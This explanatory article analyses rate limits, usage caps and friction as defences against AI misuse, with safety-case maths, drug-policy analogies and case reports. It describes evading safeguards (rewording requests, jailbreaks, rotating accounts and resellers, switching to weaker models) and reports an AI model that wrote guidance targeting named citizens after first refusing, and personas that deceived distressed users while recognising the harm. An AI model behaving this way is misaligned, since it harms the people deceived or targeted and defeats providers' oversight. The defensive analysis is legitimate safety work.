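# Rate limits, usage caps and deliberate friction as safeguards against AI misuse

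## What are rate limits, usage caps and deliberate friction?

Rate limits, usage caps and deliberate friction restrict how much a person can do with an online service, or how easily. A rate limit is a ceiling on use in a short period, such as 60 requests a minute. A usage cap, also called a quota, is a ceiling on total use over a longer period, such as a day or a month. Friction is a deliberate delay, question, price or check that makes an action harder without forbidding it. Companies that sell access to AI models use all three, mostly for ordinary business reasons, and this does not establish whether the measures also reduce misuse.

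Misuse here means a person or organisation using an AI model to cause harm or break the provider's rules. Safety researchers often define it more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits the term to cases where a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The broader definition used here also covers a competitor that collects a model's answers to train its own model, which breaks the provider's terms even if nobody gets hurt.

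A query is one request to a model together with its answer. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers generally bill by the token. People type queries into a chat window, while programs send them through an interface called an API. A program can send thousands of queries in the time a person takes to type one. An account is the record a provider uses to identify a customer, which may be one person with an email address or a company with ten thousand employees.

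### How limits differ from content safeguards

Content safeguards depend on what a user asks or what the model answers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of harm and can block it. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers on its servers that can stop an answer partway through, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' controls.

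Rate limits and usage caps apply regardless of content, so a query about a sonnet counts the same as one about a phishing email. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords them. Limits and caps have the advantage that rewording a request doesn't change how it is counted. Their drawback is that they cannot distinguish a fraudster from a busy translator.

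The same guidelines contain a table of ways to reduce misuse, with separate entries for refusal training, detecting and blocking bad requests, and restricting who can reach a model's riskier capabilities. It has no entry for numerical limits on use. The institute calls the table non-exhaustive, so the omission only weakly suggests that limits were not the first thing its staff thought of.

### The token bucket

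The usual way to enforce a rate limit is an algorithm called the token bucket. Network engineers use it to cap the traffic from one sender, and Anthropic uses it to enforce its API limits, according to *Rate limits*, the company's current guide for API customers. A "token" here is a permit to send something, not a unit of text.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, defines a bucket by the rate *r* at which permits enter it and the capacity *B*, the most permits it can hold.

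1. The bucket starts full, with *B* permits.
2. New permits arrive at *r* per second. If the bucket is already full, they spill over and are lost.
3. When a request comes in, the system checks whether the bucket holds enough permits for it. The price is one permit if the operator counts requests, or more for a bigger request if the operator counts size.
4. If there are enough, the system removes them and serves the request. If there are not, it leaves the bucket alone and either rejects the request, holds it until enough permits have built up, or lets it through at low priority.

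AI providers generally reject. The customer's program receives an error, often with the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

Suppose a bucket holds 60 permits and refills at one a second, and each request costs one permit. A program that has been idle can send 60 requests in an instant. The next one fails, and from then on the program gets one request a second. In the first minute it can therefore send 120, twice what "60 a minute" seems to promise. Over any stretch of *t* seconds from a full bucket, the bound is

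requests ≤ *rt* + *B*

Each request uses up a permit, and the only permits available are the *B* in the bucket at the start and the *rt* added since. With a bucket of 60 and one new permit per second, the maximum is 86,400 + 60 = 86,460 requests on the first day. Over 30 days it is 2,592,060, so the initial burst makes little difference to the total.

So a rate limit that a person at a keyboard would never notice allows a program tens of thousands of requests a day. The rate limit does put a ceiling on total use, but one too high to matter much. A usage cap limits the total directly. If the provider adds a cap of 1,000 requests a day, the same program reaches it after 940 seconds, a little under 16 minutes, and can make no more requests until the next day.

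Engineers routinely combine rate limits and usage caps. The textbook chapter describes a sender who must stay within two buckets, a small, fast one that caps the peak rate and a larger, slower one that caps the long-run average. Anthropic combines per-minute limits with a monthly spending ceiling.

The way a limit is enforced can change how much use it allows. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts. According to Google's documentation, daily quotas for its Gemini API reset at midnight Pacific time, so a customer can use up one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Usage counts can also lag. Databricks, which hosts models for businesses, explains in *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services* that its system records usage only after it has sent a response. Several requests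 that arrive together can therefore all get through before any of them is counted, although the average settles to the limit over time.

### What providers count, and against whom

A limit must specify what it counts and who or what it applies to. The current documentation from OpenAI (*Rate limits*) and the French developer Mistral (*Usage limits*) can be read alongside the three guides already mentioned.

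| Provider | Short-period limits | Longer-period caps | Counted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Monthly spending | Organisation, with optional lower limits for parts of it |
| OpenAI | Requests, tokens, images and audio minutes per minute | Requests or tokens per day; monthly usage in dollars | Organisation and project |
| Google | Requests, input tokens and images per minute; dollars per ten minutes | Requests per day; a billing cap | Project |
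| Mistral | Requests per second; tokens per minute | Tokens per month; monthly spending | Workspace |
| Databricks | Requests and tokens per minute | None described | Whole service, user group or user |

The unit a limit counts determines which uses it restricts. A request limit does little against someone who wants one very long answer, and many tiny probes can fit under a token limit. Providers therefore usually set several limits at once and stop the customer at whichever is reached first. A chat service can also cap conversation turns, the number of exchanges before the user has to start afresh, which restricts only long conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict sudden growth in traffic too, so a customer whose usage jumps can get an error while still under every per-minute limit.

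Rate limits for API customers are high. On the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers, an organisation can send Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, up to 4,000 requests a minute, with limits of 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. To use all 4,000 requests, it would have to average no more than 125 input tokens and 25 output tokens per request. Most customers therefore reach the token limits first, and over a month the tier's $500 spending cap is more restrictive than either the request or token limits.

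Most of the limits in the table apply to an organisation, a project or a workspace, and none applies to an individual person as such. OpenAI states that its limits do not apply at the user level. A business that builds a chatbot on the API can have a million users, but the provider counts them all as one customer. OWASP's *Input threats*, security guidance from a non-profit that works on software safety, recommends counting per user, per session or per API key (the secret code that identifies a program to the provider). Where the operator cannot reliably identify users, it suggests counting by network address or device characteristics. It also suggests an overall limit across all users.

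A provider could also count usage by payment card or by verified person. Hundreds of students may share one network address, and one person can hold several cards. Only a limit tied to a verified identity comes close to limiting each individual, and it requires the provider to find out who its users are. With weaker identifiers, someone can get a larger allowance by opening more accounts.

### Four kinds of friction

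Deliberate friction places a burden on users but still lets them act if they accept it. There are four kinds, classified by the type of burden.

One form of friction is delay. Google admits customers to its second paid tier once they have spent $100 and three days have passed since their first successful payment. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. A chat service might also make users wait a few minutes after they send many messages in quick succession.

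A prompt to reconsider interrupts the user with a question or a warning and then lets them carry on. A familiar example is a box with the question "Do you really want to post this?" Such a prompt takes only a second or two of attention, so any effect it has must come mainly from users changing their minds.

A price can be a charge for each query or a sum that customers must spend before they get more access. OpenAI's lowest paid API tier requires $5 of credit, which is trivial for one account but adds up to $5,000 for a thousand accounts.

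A service can require proof of identity or effort before granting access, such as an identity document, a working phone number or a solved puzzle. OWASP suggests making extra accounts harder to open with identity verification, a second login factor, and CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to hinder automated sign-ups.

The line between limits and friction is less firm than the definitions suggest, because many rate limits and usage caps only slow down someone with money and patience. A customer who hits a per-minute limit waits a few seconds, and one who hits a tier's monthly cap can usually move up a tier by spending more. Anthropic's largest customers negotiate their own terms and have no monthly spending cap.

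### Why providers set limits

Most limits exist to ration scarce computing power and to keep a customer's faulty program from running up a large bill overnight. Databricks cites capacity and cost as reasons for its limits, and Mistral cites cost. OpenAI says its limits are meant to protect against abuse or misuse, give all customers fair access, and control the load on its servers.

That list includes misuse, but OpenAI's example is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests to overload it, which is an attack on the service that harms OpenAI or its other customers. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the same kind of attack as *Excessive Queries* in its catalogue of attack techniques, and describes it as large numbers of otherwise normal queries sent to overwhelm a system and raise its running costs. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also includes using a model's answers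 to copy it. None of these definitions covers a person who needs only a dozen queries to write a convincing scam.

Anthropic's reasons are more mixed. It says its limits are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and later mentions accidental overspending and fair distribution. New organisations may start below the standard limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. OpenAI advises businesses that build on its API to cap each user's usage, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap, to protect against automated, high-volume misuse.

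OpenAI automatically raises customers' rate limits as they buy more credit. A customer who has bought $500 of credit in total gets 40 times as many tokens per minute on the company's flagship model as one who has bought $5. This is a sensible way to ration capacity and manage credit risk. A payment record also provides some evidence against fraud, but very little about what the customer is using the model for.

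A limit built for security would probably look different. According to OWASP's guidance, ordinary rate limits protect performance, but limits on AI systems should mainly slow the repeated experiments behind many attacks. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. At the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic permits on its lowest standard tier, 10,000 very short queries would take two and a half minutes. With 500-token answers, the output limit for Fable 5.2 would stretch that to 50 minutes.

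The existence of a limit is no evidence that a company set it for safety, let alone that it works. A limit set to save money might still prevent harm by accident. To find out whether a measure works, researchers have to check whether harmful use falls when it is introduced or tightened, or rises when it is removed.

A measure counts as a safeguard only if it reduces harmful use by a larger proportion than legitimate use. Reducing harmful use is too easy a test on its own, since a provider could pass it by switching the service off. Suppose one query in a thousand is harmful, and a new cap cuts all use by a fifth. The cap isn't a safeguard, because one query in a thousand is still harmful.

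## How can a small added cost prevent a harmful act?

A delay or a charge applies equally to every user. It can still reduce harmful use by a larger proportion than legitimate use if people who mean harm need more queries than others or tolerate less delay or expense.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this idea mathematically. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Novices can get past the developer's safeguards if they try for long enough, and the developer wants to know whether the time this takes would put most of them off.

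### Risk as a matter of time

A novice, in this model, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from each success. The chance of success depends on how much time *t* the novice puts in. Some people give up in the third week and others carry on for a year, so the risk averages over everyone's persistence:

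*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The integral runs over all times from zero upwards. Clymer and colleagues call *f* the "willingness to pay" distribution, although it is measured in days rather than money.

The success curve *p* depends on what help is available. Write *p*₀ for the curve with no AI assistant, *p*₁ for an assistant without safeguards and *p*₂ for one with them, and number the risks to match. The other terms stay the same. The "uplift" is the extra risk that the safeguarded assistant creates:

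*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

In the paper's equation for *R*₀, *p*₁ is a misprint for *p*₀, which the text defines for this purpose. Anyone who used the equation as printed would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one and conclude that any working safeguard makes the uplift negative.

Safeguards enter through one more equation. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant makes *Q* harmful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the additional time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Then

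*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

After *r* answered requests, the novice has the same chance of success as without the safeguards, but reaches that point *E*(*r*) days later. The answers are just as useful, but the project takes longer, so more people give up before the end.

To estimate *E*, the developer pays a red team to try to break the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered over time. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned instead of banning them, which would waste their effort. For each such ban, it adds to the tester's total the time a separate team needed to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The safeguards in the example don't include a rate limit or a usage cap, but a cap fits the framework easily because it lowers *Q*.

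Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can set up each one to err towards overstating the risk.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least the two weeks that make up an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
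4. The AI assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, but spend more time evading safeguards.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answered requests a day and would gain nothing much from more.

The second assumption leaves out people whom the obstacles discourage from starting, so on this point the model understates deterrence. The fourth leaves out money and the fear of getting caught. The fifth seems to overstate the effect of the obstacles, since a novice who finds each query slow has reason to ask fewer and better ones. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it is more useful for seeing which quantities matter than for predicting the number of attacks.

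### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A harmful project needs 200 queries, and each user makes 10 a day, so it takes 20 days. A user succeeds if and only if they finish. The time before users give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still working after *t* days is e^(−*t*/30). With no safeguards, 51% last the 20 days.

Now suppose that each query takes an extra 0.2 days, or just under five hours. Over 200 queries, that adds 40 days, which brings the project to 60 days, and 14% of people last that long. With a cap of five queries a day instead, the project would take 40 days and 26% would last that long.

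| Project | Measure | Days needed | Share who persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 queries | None | 20 | 51% |
| 200 queries | Cap of 5 queries a day | 40 | 26% |
| 200 queries | 0.2 days added per query | 60 | 14% |
| 3 queries | None | 0.3 | 99% |
| 3 queries | Cap of 5 queries a day | 0.3 | 99% |
| 3 queries | 0.2 days added per query | 0.9 | 97% |

If the time people persist before giving up is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, adding *d* days to a project deters a fraction 1 − e^(−*d*/30) of those who would otherwise have finished, however long the project already was. Forty extra days deter 74% of them. For a harm that needs three queries, the same delay per query adds only 0.6 days and deters 2%, and the cap has no effect. The deterrent effect therefore depends mostly on how many queries a harm requires, which varies widely between uses of AI.

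Strictly speaking, the model does not cover a harm that takes only three queries, because its first assumption rules out any success in under two weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

The novice could also work without the assistant. If the project took 90 days unaided, 5% of people would still finish it. The assistant would raise that share by 46 percentage points without the added delay and by about 9 with it. Once the delay pushes the total time past 90 days, further delay achieves nothing, because the novice would finish sooner alone.

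The example makes friction look more effective partly because it uses an exponential curve. Suppose instead that half the people are impulsive and last 5 days on average, while the other half are determined and last 55. The overall mean is still 30 days, but now 36% finish the 20-day project and 17% finish the 60-day one. The delay therefore deters about half of the would-be finishers instead of three-quarters, because nearly all the impulsive people would have dropped out before day 20 anyway. This is a problem for the theory because friction adds up most over long projects, and the people who take on long projects and stick with them are the hardest to deter.

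The other assumption is that the delay falls on the right people. In the safety case, *E*(*r*) is the time users spend defeating refusals and classifiers, and people with innocent questions mostly spend none. If a provider instead made every user wait five hours for each answer, people would stop using the service. A cap is milder, but it may have to be very low to slow this kind of novice. In the paper's illustrative evidence, experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answered queries a day. Only a cap below three would slow that person down, and it would also stop almost anyone who uses the assistant for work.

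Delay also gives the provider time to respond, as in OWASP's example of the week-long attack. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. They leave harms that take only a few days as an open question.

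### Why low-profit attacks are easier to deter

For criminals who want money, the relevant cost is usually financial. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that security engineers are wrong to try to protect ordinary internet users against every technically possible attack. These attackers have limited gains and real costs, and they must make a profit on average. They also need techniques that work on a large population, either because extra targets add little cost or because they can cheaply find the few worth attacking.

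Florêncio and Herley (2011) use the same reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year even though attackers have so many openings. In their example, an attacker can get into an occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This looks easy against one victim, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, and an attacker who tried would go bankrupt.

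An attack on one target is worth making if *qG* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that it works, *G* the gain if it does and *c* the cost of trying. An added cost *k* stops the attack if *k* is larger than the margin *qG* − *c*, however large the attacker's total profit is.

In another invented case, a fraudster sends a million messages. One in 10,000 recipients falls for the scam and loses $50, so the fraudster takes in $5,000, or half a cent per message. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, the profit is $4,000. An additional cent per message turns that profit into a $6,000 loss. A second fraudster spends a week sending 50 messages to one company's finance director, with a one in ten chance of getting $20,000. This attack is worth $2,000 on average, and the additional cent per message raises its cost by only 50 cents.

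Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost is almost independent of the number of people attacked, from non-scalable or targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. Because targeted attackers reach far fewer people, they have to choose victims who are worth more than average. They therefore tend to have a larger margin on each message, so a small charge that ruins a mass mailer hardly affects them.

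This is an economic argument, not an experiment, and it applies only to attackers motivated by money. Someone who wants revenge on a former partner doesn't need to break even. The argument also depends on the cost of researching a victim staying the same. A language model that can cheaply find the names of a million people's dogs would make some attacks profitable that were not in 2011, although a charge per query would apply to the research as well as the messages.

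### Smaller packs of paracetamol

Laws that limit how much of a medicine a customer can buy are fairly similar to usage caps, and researchers have years of data on them. One such law concerned acts that are often impulsive. In the exponential model, if people persist for two hours on average instead of 30 days, a one-hour delay deters 39% of them, so friction could matter even for an act that takes only one step.

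In September 1998 the UK restricted the pack sizes of paracetamol (acetaminophen) sold in shops and pharmacies, aiming to reduce deaths and liver damage from overdoses. Interviews with patients had suggested that many had overdosed on impulse, using medicine already in the house.

*A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports the longest evaluation. In an interrupted time series analysis, the researchers fitted a trend to the quarterly number of deaths in England and Wales before the law, extended it to the end of 2009 and compared it with the actual number. Deaths from paracetamol poisoning that coroners recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent were 43% below the trend, or 765 fewer over 11 and a quarter years. On the more conservative assumption that deaths would not have risen without the law, the reduction was 36%.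 Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61%, but that result was not statistically significant under the conservative assumption.

Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had earlier examined annual death rates from 1993 to 2004. They too found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths after the law, of 2.69 per million people from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. But deaths from aspirin and antidepressant poisoning fell similarly, and they concluded that there was little evidence the law was responsible. In a commentary published alongside, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) noted that average deaths had fallen from 212 to 154 a year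 and that readers might well find this conclusion puzzling.

Aspirin is a poor comparison, as Morgan and colleagues concede, because the same law restricted aspirin packs. The comparison with antidepressants is harder to dismiss, because people got those on prescription. With five more years of data, Gunnell and colleagues found that deaths from all other drug poisonings had also declined by 25%, but gradually, without a sudden drop in 1998. Adjusting for that decline hardly changed their estimate. However, the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappears if the analysis dates the change from January 1998, when manufacturers began to change their packs, although the downward trend remains. The law probably prevented deaths, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as 765.

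The effect on non-fatal overdoses is also unclear. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, cites reductions of 11% to 31% in hospital admissions for self-poisoning in five of six studies of the UK limits, but rates the review behind those figures as critically low in quality. At the Oxford hospital that Gunnell and colleagues followed, presentations for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 after it. If deaths fell but overdoses did not, the limit may have worked mainly by making overdoses less dangerous, because people had less paracetamol at home when a crisis came.

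Patients' accounts are broadly consistent with this. Gunnell and colleagues report interviews with 60 people treated in Oxford after larger overdoses. Half had taken the overdose within an hour of first thinking about it. Yet about 90% said that smaller packs would not have stopped them, and nine had knowingly got round the purchase limit. The interviews cannot show how many people the limit protected, because they included only people who had taken a larger overdose despite it.

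*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between impulsive and determined people more clearly. Of 127 patients at the same hospital in 2022, 77% had used only what was already at home, while the others had bought some or all of it for the purpose. Those who relied on purchases scored higher on a standard scale of suicidal intent, and 71% of everyone who had bought some needed specific medical treatment, compared with 43% of those who used what was at home. A purchase limit therefore affects the more determined group directly, and the impulsive group earlier, through the amount their household keeps.

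A stricter limit does not necessarily achieve more. Ireland allows smaller packs of paracetamol than the UK, but Gunnell and colleagues found no clear difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries. Irish shops may have followed the sales rules less closely. Paracetamol overdoses still lead to about 5,800 hospital admissions a year in Scotland, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of health records there.

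### Limits on pseudoephedrine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines, is also used to make methamphetamine. People who buy it for the drug trade or their own drug-making plan ahead, buy repeatedly and often make money from it. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the medicine out of customers' reach. Most also required buyers to show identification. A federal law then capped each customer's monthly purchases and required proof of identity at the counter, as *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes.

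Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared the change in each state after its law with the change over the same months in states that had not yet acted, a method called difference-in-differences. The number of drug laboratories that police discovered was already falling nationally before most of the laws took effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to the laws.

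The laws reduced the number of laboratories by an estimated 36%. The reduction was 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for mid-sized ones and 22% for the largest, though the figure for the largest was not statistically significant. Production capacity within a state, based on how much each laboratory could make, fell by about 26%. These estimates rely on laboratories the police discovered, and in some places the police used the shops' logbooks to find suspects. If the logbooks made discovery more likely, the true reduction was larger.

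But people went on using the drug. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in its price, arrests, or positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, and purity rose slightly if it changed at all. They attribute this to users getting methamphetamine from elsewhere. Small laboratories had supplied only about a third of US consumption in 2004, by the government's estimate, and imports from Mexico were growing.

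*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies of laws like these. One of them, by Freylejer and Orr (2023), estimates that the controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%, but that Mexican imports took over enough of the market to cancel 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. As with the novice who can finish the project without the AI assistant, making one route harder does little when another is about as easy.

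Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of the 37 interventions they examined effective. Retail limits did worst, with 7 successes out of 25. Large producers don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies, so a cap on pharmacy customers doesn't affect them. Five of the ten controls on wholesale trade worked, as did both shutdowns of companies that were diverting chemicals in bulk. After one such shutdown in 1995, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by half, but they were nearly back to their earlier level within 18 months.

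Small producers also adapted over time. The yearly number of laboratory incidents, which includes dump sites and seized equipment, fell from 24,155 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007, then climbed to 15,314 in 2010, according to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* Dobkin and colleagues' data end in March 2008 and so miss most of the rebound. In *Drug Control* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributes the rise to new ways of making the drug and obtaining the ingredient.

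Organisers got around the limits on pseudoephedrine purchases by "smurfing", which meant recruiting groups of people who each bought up to the legal limit. Several states responded with electronic systems that tracked purchases across shops. Houck (2013) reports in *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine* that GAO found tracking helped to enforce the limits but did not reduce the number of laboratory incidents. The systems could stop one person from buying too much, but each smurf stayed within the limit. Organisers still found smurfing worthwhile, even though recruiting people with real identity documents is much more trouble than opening extra accounts on an AI service.

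Two states went further and required a prescription. After Mississippi did so in 2010, laboratory seizures there fell by another 50% to 77%, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. Oregon had introduced the same rule in 2006, when it had few laboratories left, and saw no further effect.

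## Which harmful uses of AI need many queries?

Limits on pseudoephedrine could restrict methamphetamine production because each batch made from it requires a certain amount. Some harmful uses of AI take millions of queries, but others may take only one.

Some harmful uses of AI need only one useful answer, so extra queries add nothing. A user working on a long project, however, returns for help repeatedly. Someone mass-producing messages, articles or images gets another one from each query, and someone copying a model's abilities needs a large collection of its answers. An autonomous agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself, needs more queries to keep working.

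Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. They probably also over-represent heavy users, who leave more evidence for investigators to find.

### One useful answer

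No published case is a clean example of harm from a single answer. The closest involves accounts linked to local security services in China. Anthropic's Claude refused to produce a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for work to suppress unrest and dissent. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. According to Anthropic, this user needed only one prompt to obtain reports that sorted people into enforcement categories.

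In another short case, a reseller's customer had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Drafting the whole application, including the experimental design and statistical plans, took about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its defences against the immune system. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. An hour of drafting would fit within almost any daily cap that professional users would accept.

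Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past content safeguards, so even someone who wants one answer may need more than one query.

### Long projects

A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and editing. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help.

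Thousands of messages over several weeks is not an unusual rate. If the total was 4,000 over 40 days, the researcher averaged 100 a day, which a programmer with a deadline could easily match. A cap of 50 a day would have doubled the length of the researcher's project, and the time-cost model suggests that some people would then give up, but the cap would have delayed a programmer working at the same rate just as much.

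A group developing missiles in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to review it and one to do research. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. A usage cap might have delayed the diagnosis. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

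The number of queries needed for a harmful software project depends on how much code it takes and has little to do with how many people the software harms. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used it to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the subscriber's account did not shut it down.

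### Mass production

A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. If each article took one query, a cap of 100 queries a day would have spread the work over about three months. A query cap does less to limit short texts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for set quantities of brief social media comments, so one query could produce many posts. A token limit would count the whole batch, but a thousand comments of 30 tokens each use only 30,000 tokens.

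Producing less text would not necessarily reduce the harm of such campaigns. Most of the French agency's articles drew little visible engagement, and so did most of the posts that OpenAI found. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report, found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters, which already had an audience.

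Fraud gains more from volume, because every additional conversation may bring in money. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. A chatbot greeted people who clicked on the network's advertisements, and human operators then used ChatGPT to help extract payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

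### The dating-app network

In a much larger operation, a China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people.

The apps targeted users in the United States. About three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas, and the rest were real people whom the studio recruited as gig workers and paid for each message, call and follow. The workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies for each worker to choose from, and an image model produced profile pictures.

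The studio made its money by capping its victims' messages and matches and selling them in-app coins to refill the quota. It told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

Content safeguards did little to stop this. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception behind it. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model continued in character.

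The volume per persona was unremarkable too:

2,360,000 messages ÷ 14 days ÷ 4,700 personas ≈ 36 messages per persona per day

Each persona had roughly five victims, and each victim accounted for about 94 messages over the fortnight, or fewer than seven a day. The average persona therefore sent about 34 messages a day, or fewer if the total includes the victims' own messages. One person might send that many in an evening of chatting. Some personas must have been busier than average, but a cap low enough to restrict the typical one would also restrict anybody who talks to a chatbot for an hour.

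The network as a whole sent about 169,000 messages a day, an average of 117 a minute. That is only 3% of the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allows on its lowest standard tier for Fable 5.2. The network used other Claude models, but the comparison suggests that a per-minute limit would have done little to slow it. A monthly spending cap of $500 would be much tighter. At the same rate, the network would send about five million messages a month, so the cap would allow a hundredth of a cent for each.

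So a cap could have restricted the network if Anthropic had counted all the network's traffic together. The studio avoided a combined count by getting access through resellers and rotating between accounts.

### Bulk copying

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has produced the largest volumes on record. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. One person sending 100 queries a day would need over 4,000 years to collect as many. In its own experiments, Anthropic also found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had gathered.

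### Autonomous agents and the tokens they spend

An agent works in a loop. It reads its instructions and a record of what it has done, chooses an action such as running a command, and adds the result to the record. Long runs therefore use many tokens, even if a person typed only one request.

One group that made heavy use of AI agents targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic traced it to Changsha, China, where two of its members were undergraduates. A lead agent split the work of probing networks among many others running in parallel. Other agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, and one such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

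With agents, a limit on tokens can affect which tasks succeed as well as how many they attempt. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Working with the security company Irregular, it gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking exercise. The agents could summarise their earlier work and so continue past the amount of text a model can read at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols,

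*S*(*T*) ≈ *S*(*T*₀) + *b* log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

where *S*(*T*) is the success rate with a budget of *T* tokens, *T*₀ is some smaller budget and *b* is the gain per doubling. About 8% of the tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

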